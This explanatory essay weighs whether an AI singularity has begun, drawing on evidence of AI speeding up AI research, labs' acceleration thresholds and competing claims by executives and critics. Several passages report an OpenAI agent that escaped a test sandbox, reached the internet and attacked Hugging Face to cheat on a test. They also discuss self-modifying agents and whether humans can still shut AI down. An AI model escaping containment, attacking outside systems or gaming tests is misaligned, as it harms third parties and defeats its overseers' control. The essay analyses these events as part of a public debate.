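Programming is a good place to look for self-improvement, because AI companies write a great deal of software. The cleanest method is a randomised trial. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, which suggests that people's own impressions are an unreliable measure.

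METR (2026) reported in February that newer models appeared to speed programmers up considerably. But its trial had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates AI's effect. A tool can thus become so useful that researchers can no longer fairly compare work done with and without it.

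Companies can measure how much code their engineers produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared version of a program) eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

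Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. But according to another entry, roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests would not have been good enough for the people who maintain the software.

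Finished software is a better measure than code, and Narayanan observed that companies release it only moderately faster than before. Even a surge in releases would not prove that a singularity is under way, because AI also makes it easy to release programs that nobody uses.

### The share of AI research done by AI

The most direct evidence of recursive self-improvement would be AI doing a growing share of the work that produces better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic reports that the share of steps in its own AI development led by Claude rose from 1% to over 25% during 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts the September figure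 at 26%.

The share of research steps that AI leads can differ from its share of progress. If every step took the same time and AI made 26% of them instantaneous, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other steps would take as long as before. The speedup could be larger if AI also sped up steps that people lead. The figure also depends on how Anthropic divides research into steps and decides who led each one. A company that broke routine programming into many small steps would report a larger share than one that counted whole projects.

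Forecasts based on the share depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the rise from 1% to 26% took eight months, a straight line would reach 50% about eight months later, while an S-shaped curve through the same points would reach it in two and a half months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but two points are not enough to tell which curve is right.

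Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. To double it through software alone, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, though she uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she raises her estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff put the benefit at about twelve times.

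That agreement is less impressive than it seems. Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the acceleration, and programmers have misjudged their own speed before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how much depends on holding computing power fixed. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With fixed computing power, labour would have to increase about 3.5 times to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic also doubled its research computing, doubling the labour would be enough, but the extra labour by itself would have made progress only 46% faster. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power, and that counting it reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half.

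Whether this weakens the case for self-improvement depends on why the company bought the computers. If it bought them because AI had given its researchers more ideas than they could test, AI caused part of that increase too. But a loop that needs more chips is slower, easier to interrupt and easier to see from outside than one that runs on software alone.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

Agreeing on a threshold in advance lets people act without agreeing on what a transition is or whether one has begun. For example, someone who thinks the Singularity is a fantasy and someone who thinks it started last year can still agree that a company should tighten its safeguards if AI doubles the pace of research. They then only have to determine whether the pace has doubled.

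Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set comparable thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025.

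| Framework | Pace of progress that crosses the threshold | Compared with | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice as fast | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | None in the definition above |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | Five times as fast, for several months | 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About twice as fast | 2020 to 2024 | AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

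OpenAI also had a lower level, "High", for a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A company whose progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" one.

A threshold based on the pace of research can give an earlier warning than one based on full automation. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also criticised the staff survey Anthropic relied on, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of this kind, because other evidence showed that it could not automate research.

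By the autumn, Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra had concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's range for the acceleration started well below a doubling, so even investigators with access to the company's internal data could not be sure that progress had doubled. The word "expect" in Anthropic's definition allows the company to act on a forecast without waiting for the range to narrow.

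The requirement that AI be the cause is harder to apply. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, the pace of Anthropic's progress may have doubled without meeting it. On Tadepalli's account, it is less clear whether the requirement is met, because AI could be responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration but not most of it. A simpler rule would measure only the pace. A large purchase of chips would sometimes trigger precautions under this rule, but faster progress leaves less time to test models whatever its cause.

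Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and a company that admits crossing one may fall behind its competitors. Pachocki proposes common limits to reduce this problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would promise not to pass a given level of loss, or of some other measure, until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

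Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, so companies could obey the limit and shift effort to that stage. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone would have allowed OpenAI to go from GPT-4o to o3 without stopping.

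## Whether it has already begun

In 2025 and 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had started. A few academics later agreed, while other experts looked at the same events and denied it.

### Who announced it

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. That June, in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

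Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, had said much the same in January 2026, and did so again in July. His reason, given in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), is that AI is "already superhuman at many things." That doesn't set 2026 apart from earlier years, when machines could already beat everyone at chess, Go and arithmetic. Altman's and Musk's July remarks both came days after OpenAI disclosed an incident during a test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in an attempt to cheat on the test.

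Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, told investors in an August letter that the singularity had begun on 1 January. Primack and Lawler (2026) obtained the letter for *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. The brothers meant a major inflection point in long-term trends, such as a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies. They use "inflection point" in the business sense of a sharp upturn, whereas in Anders Sandberg's list it is where progress begins to slow. By their definition, the spread of the internet would probably count as a singularity too. Kahn reports that they also wrote that Stripe had been "operating on that basis" since January. If so, they decided this before they had any of the 2026 business figures that the company now cites.

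Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, made the most careful case in a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He published the text as *Import AI 477*. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and he said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had started. He argued that for half a century most countries had needed more and more researchers while each researcher achieved less. AI might reverse that trend because it can do some of the researchers' work.

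Clark drew his evidence from several fields. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI had contributed to famous mathematical results, helped biologists design viruses from scratch, and learned to operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark was most impressed that a single general-purpose model could do most of these things, so an improvement to it might speed up many sciences at once.

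These examples show that AI is contributing to science, but Clark's definition requires more than that. He expects science as a whole to accelerate "in the coming years." By his own definition, then, he has good evidence that a singularity may be coming and weaker evidence that it has begun.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May 2026 he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity," which suggests that the climb has begun but not its steep part. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity" and speaks of "the AI exponential."

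In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, posted on 15 September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him thought it implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents escaping from containment and AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, and that would be the time to panic. Both have now happened, and he concludes that the Singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed." He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

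Aaronson's test is whether he would have agreed in 2006, if someone had sent him the news of those few weeks, that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He is sure that he would. The test is a good defence against the AI effect, because it holds people to the standard they had before machines met it. Its weakness is that people in 2006 would have assumed a great deal that wasn't in the news. They might have expected a machine able to solve Navier–Stokes to be able to unload a dishwasher too. If Aaronson had also learned that he would still be doing household chores, and had seen the latest figures for economic growth, he might have hesitated.

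The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit (2026) wrote in *The Singularity* on 8 December that pure mathematics had now hit the singularity. He limited the claim to that "very narrow field".

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay defends two claims. One is that a takeoff has begun, and the other is that living through it will be fairly comfortable.

In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman starts by noting how normal the world still looks. Robots do not walk the streets, people still die of disease, and going to space is still hard. He thinks the least likely part of the work is over, because the discoveries behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 will take AI very far. He calls ChatGPT in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, by which he seems to mean its reach. Hundreds of millions of people use it, so even a small flaw in its aims could do a great deal of harm.

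In Altman's account, the takeoff depends on several feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, and might let them do ten years' work in one year or one month. He concedes that this is different from an AI rewriting itself without help, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." AI also earns money, which pays for more data centres. Robots might create another loop. People would have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of the electricity it uses. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about as much as an oven uses in a little over a second.

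The evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development in June 2025 was weak. Altman cites scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times more productive. But in METR's trial from the same year, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports like these deserve little weight.

Sam Altman's forecasts have held up better than the evidence he gave. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out new insights, and AI produced new mathematics that year. He thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would be abundant by the 2030s, though people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

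Altman's case for comfort is largely psychological. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. As he puts it: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He describes progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical when facing forwards and flat when looking back. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects society to grow rich quickly enough to consider new policies, and people to find new things to do. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hopes we would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now.

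Smooth exponential growth can still be too fast for people to adapt to. Growth that doubles something every ten years and growth that doubles it every month both follow smooth curves, but only the slower one gives people time to retrain. Altman cites the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as a reason for confidence, but handloom weavers' pay collapsed during that change. An exponential curve also has no special point, so it can't show that a takeoff began in 2025 rather than decades earlier.

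Altman ends the essay by proposing that researchers first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI pursues what people really want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which satisfies its users' wish to keep scrolling but works against everything else they want. Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it, and society would set broad limits on how people could use it. The event horizon in the opening sentence suggests a point of no return, but Altman thinks people can still make choices that decide how well things go.

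Readers disagreed about the purpose of Altman's essay. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports that some wondered what new discovery had prompted it, while others accused Altman of shameless hype. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* takes the essay seriously but also reads it as persuasion, starting with the essay's title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts but objects that the essay tries to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

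### Frozen models and borrowed goals

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think Altman is wrong. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), they say that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they take from Vernor Vinge. Machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They argue that today's AI does neither.

Their case against self-improvement starts from how language models work. Training sets a model's billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face had the same parameters afterwards, so it learned nothing from the experience. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data that people had selected, tens of thousands of chips and a huge amount of energy. AI can help by writing code or generating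 training data, but people start and direct the process.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kahn describes, supports this argument but also shows its limits. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built a programming agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, the agent picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, studies how that version performed, and makes one change. The archive keeps even versions that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may depend on them. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on a standard programming test had risen from 20% to 50%. But the agent had changed only the software around a language model, such as the tools the model could use, not the model itself. The gains carried over when the researchers swapped in a different model.

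Riemer and Peter describe current systems accurately, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require any single model to change itself. I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, which the first could do without changing itself. The important question is how much of the work of building each new model people still do. Axios reports that people choose the research goals, check the results and run the enormous computing facilities, which is a good deal of the work. By Anthropic's count, though, Claude leads a fast-growing share of the steps.

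The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar view. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks AI still lacks the ability to keep learning, so using it is like working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day at the job.

Riemer and Peter also argue that AI has no goals of its own, because an agent's goal sits in text outside the model and software has to feed it back in at every step. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about the Hugging Face attack. He said that escaping from a test environment is one part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut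 them down.

This is a good reason not to treat the attack as an awakening. It is less reassuring about control, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to attack another company. A machine whose goal came from someone else can still do things its owners would have forbidden. Riemer and Peter accept that this is a concern, and blame OpenAI's poor security.

They reject any comparison between human and machine intelligence, for much the same reason as Kevin Kelly, who argues that the two can't be ranked on a single scale. They say that a machine without a body, needs or any stake in the world has a different kind of intelligence, and that people see a mind in it because it talks like them. But they accept that AI will do better than most people at legal drafting, programming and explaining diagnoses kindly to patients. If machines took over enough of this kind of work, they could end up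 making the decisions even if no one could say whether they were more intelligent than humans.

The psychologist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the singularity. His criticism of Altman and Musk was fair, though Clark later gave a definition. Marcus also points to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. The rehiring is evidence against the idea that AI has transformed the economy, but not against rapid progress inside a few laboratories, which could take years to reach ordinary offices.

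### Whether Altman changed the definition

Altman's gradual version of the singularity is not new, because Ray Kurzweil had already defined the singularity as a period and denied that it was a discrete event. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts the two men and unfairly attributes an unmistakable break to Kurzweil. The Atlantic has argued that Altman changed the definition, and he did move away from Vinge, who saw the singularity as a wall beyond which every existing model of the future fails.

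The claim that the singularity has already begun is hard to test because almost anything could confirm it. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Dramatic change would support the claim, but so would ordinary life, on the grounds that wonders have become routine. People also got used to aeroplanes and telephones, so growing used to AI is very weak evidence that a takeoff is under way.

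Separating the meanings makes the claims easier to judge.

| Meaning | Who uses it | What it would require | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | The Collisons and Clark | A large and lasting speed-up in technology or the economy | Strong for AI and mathematics, suggestive for new businesses, not visible in overall economic growth |
| Limit on prediction | Vinge, whom Clark quotes | Well-informed forecasts failing in many fields | Forecasts about mathematics failed badly, but Altman's main forecast for 2026 came true |
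| Intelligence explosion | Altman, in a "larval" form; Riemer and Peter, who deny it | Each generation of AI speeding up the next, with less and less human work | AI leads more of the research and progress has roughly doubled in pace, but the cause is disputed |
| Loss of human control | Jackson and Marcus, who deny it | AI that people cannot stop or overrule | Models have broken out of tests, but people still set the goals and can shut the models down |

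Most people who say the singularity has begun mean that change is accelerating or that an intelligence explosion is in its early stages. Most who deny it would require a completed feedback loop or a loss of control, so both groups can be right. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepts that a gentler singularity may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

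Agreeing on a definition would not end every dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met. Such disagreements are most likely over the explosion row, because Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence about why its research sped up.

### What the speakers stand to gain

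Altman, Musk and Clark help run companies that sell AI, and the belief that AI is about to transform the world attracts customers, investors and staff. The Collisons also have a financial interest. According to Primack and Lawler, 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms build on Stripe's platform, and Stripe had just agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, which directs requests to different AI models.

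The brothers also used the singularity to explain why Stripe should remain a private company. They said staying private let it make acquisitions and long-term investments without diluting its shareholders. *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) reports that the technology site The Decoder suspected this was an excuse. A private company faces less regulation and needn't publish its accounts, and its founders keep control.

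In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes the broader accusation that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. If the public believed both claims, it would have little reason to regulate their companies and good reason to trust them. But someone can believe that a transition has started without believing that it is unstoppable, and the executives' evidence, where they give any, supports only the claim that it has started.

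A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose an AI executive would have a 90% chance of announcing the singularity if it had begun and a 60% chance if it had not. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that it had begun should raise that to about 27% on hearing the announcement. Similar announcements from several executives add less evidence than they seem to, because the executives share the same incentive.

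Clark describes himself with unusual openness as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and says he is trying to be clear about his own culpability. His openness is to his credit, but it does not change the evidence.

The sceptics also have interests. Jackson recommends better governance of technology, and his firm sells advice on it. Riemer and Peter call for more education, and the university's copy of their article ends with an offer to develop custom courses. Jensen Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up," though he might be expected to welcome it because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on.

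Aaronson, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, built his career on proving theorems. He now thinks machines have taken over that role, and he writes that he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers. He could be mistaken, and someone whose field has just been overturned may overestimate how much has changed elsewhere. But his testimony deserves more weight because it undercuts his own profession and he has nothing obvious to gain from it.

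### Seeing it and disagreeing about it

Kelly holds that people can recognise a transition only in hindsight. If one is under way, the announcements by Altman, Clark and Aaronson count against that view, because all three have said so while it was happening, and at least Clark and Aaronson gave reasons that others could check. If it isn't, they have raised a false alarm, which is no evidence against Kelly. Their confidence alone can't settle which of these is true.

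Kelly could also answer that they have noticed the speed and missed the deeper change in the rules. Woit's experience partly supports this. He says that what follows the singularity in mathematics is still hard to imagine. He also thinks nobody predicted that the results of superintelligence would reach the world as cryptic posts on X, surrounded by "an immense sea of garbage", and as computer code that people can't read. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000.) Still, Woit easily saw that something enormous had happened to his field, though in a form he hadn't expected.

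What people see depends partly on where they work, as it did in Manchester and rural Hampshire in 1810, but the two sides mostly agree about the events. Neither side denies that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, or that people then shut them down. Altman admits that AI doesn't yet improve itself unaided, and Riemer and Peter admit that it is reshaping a great deal of work. They disagree about what to call this visible change and what will follow.

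People could lose the ability to take back control from AI without noticing. Bostrom compares the singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller would not notice. For AI, the horizon would be the point after which people could no longer take back control. Marcus is confident that we haven't reached it, since we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and he says greed is the main reason we don't.

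OpenAI's success in stopping two models during a test is poor evidence for that. Switching off the AI that hospitals, banks and armies rely on would be a different task, and nobody has tried it. If greed is enough to stop people from trying, the off switch may be less useful than Marcus suggests.
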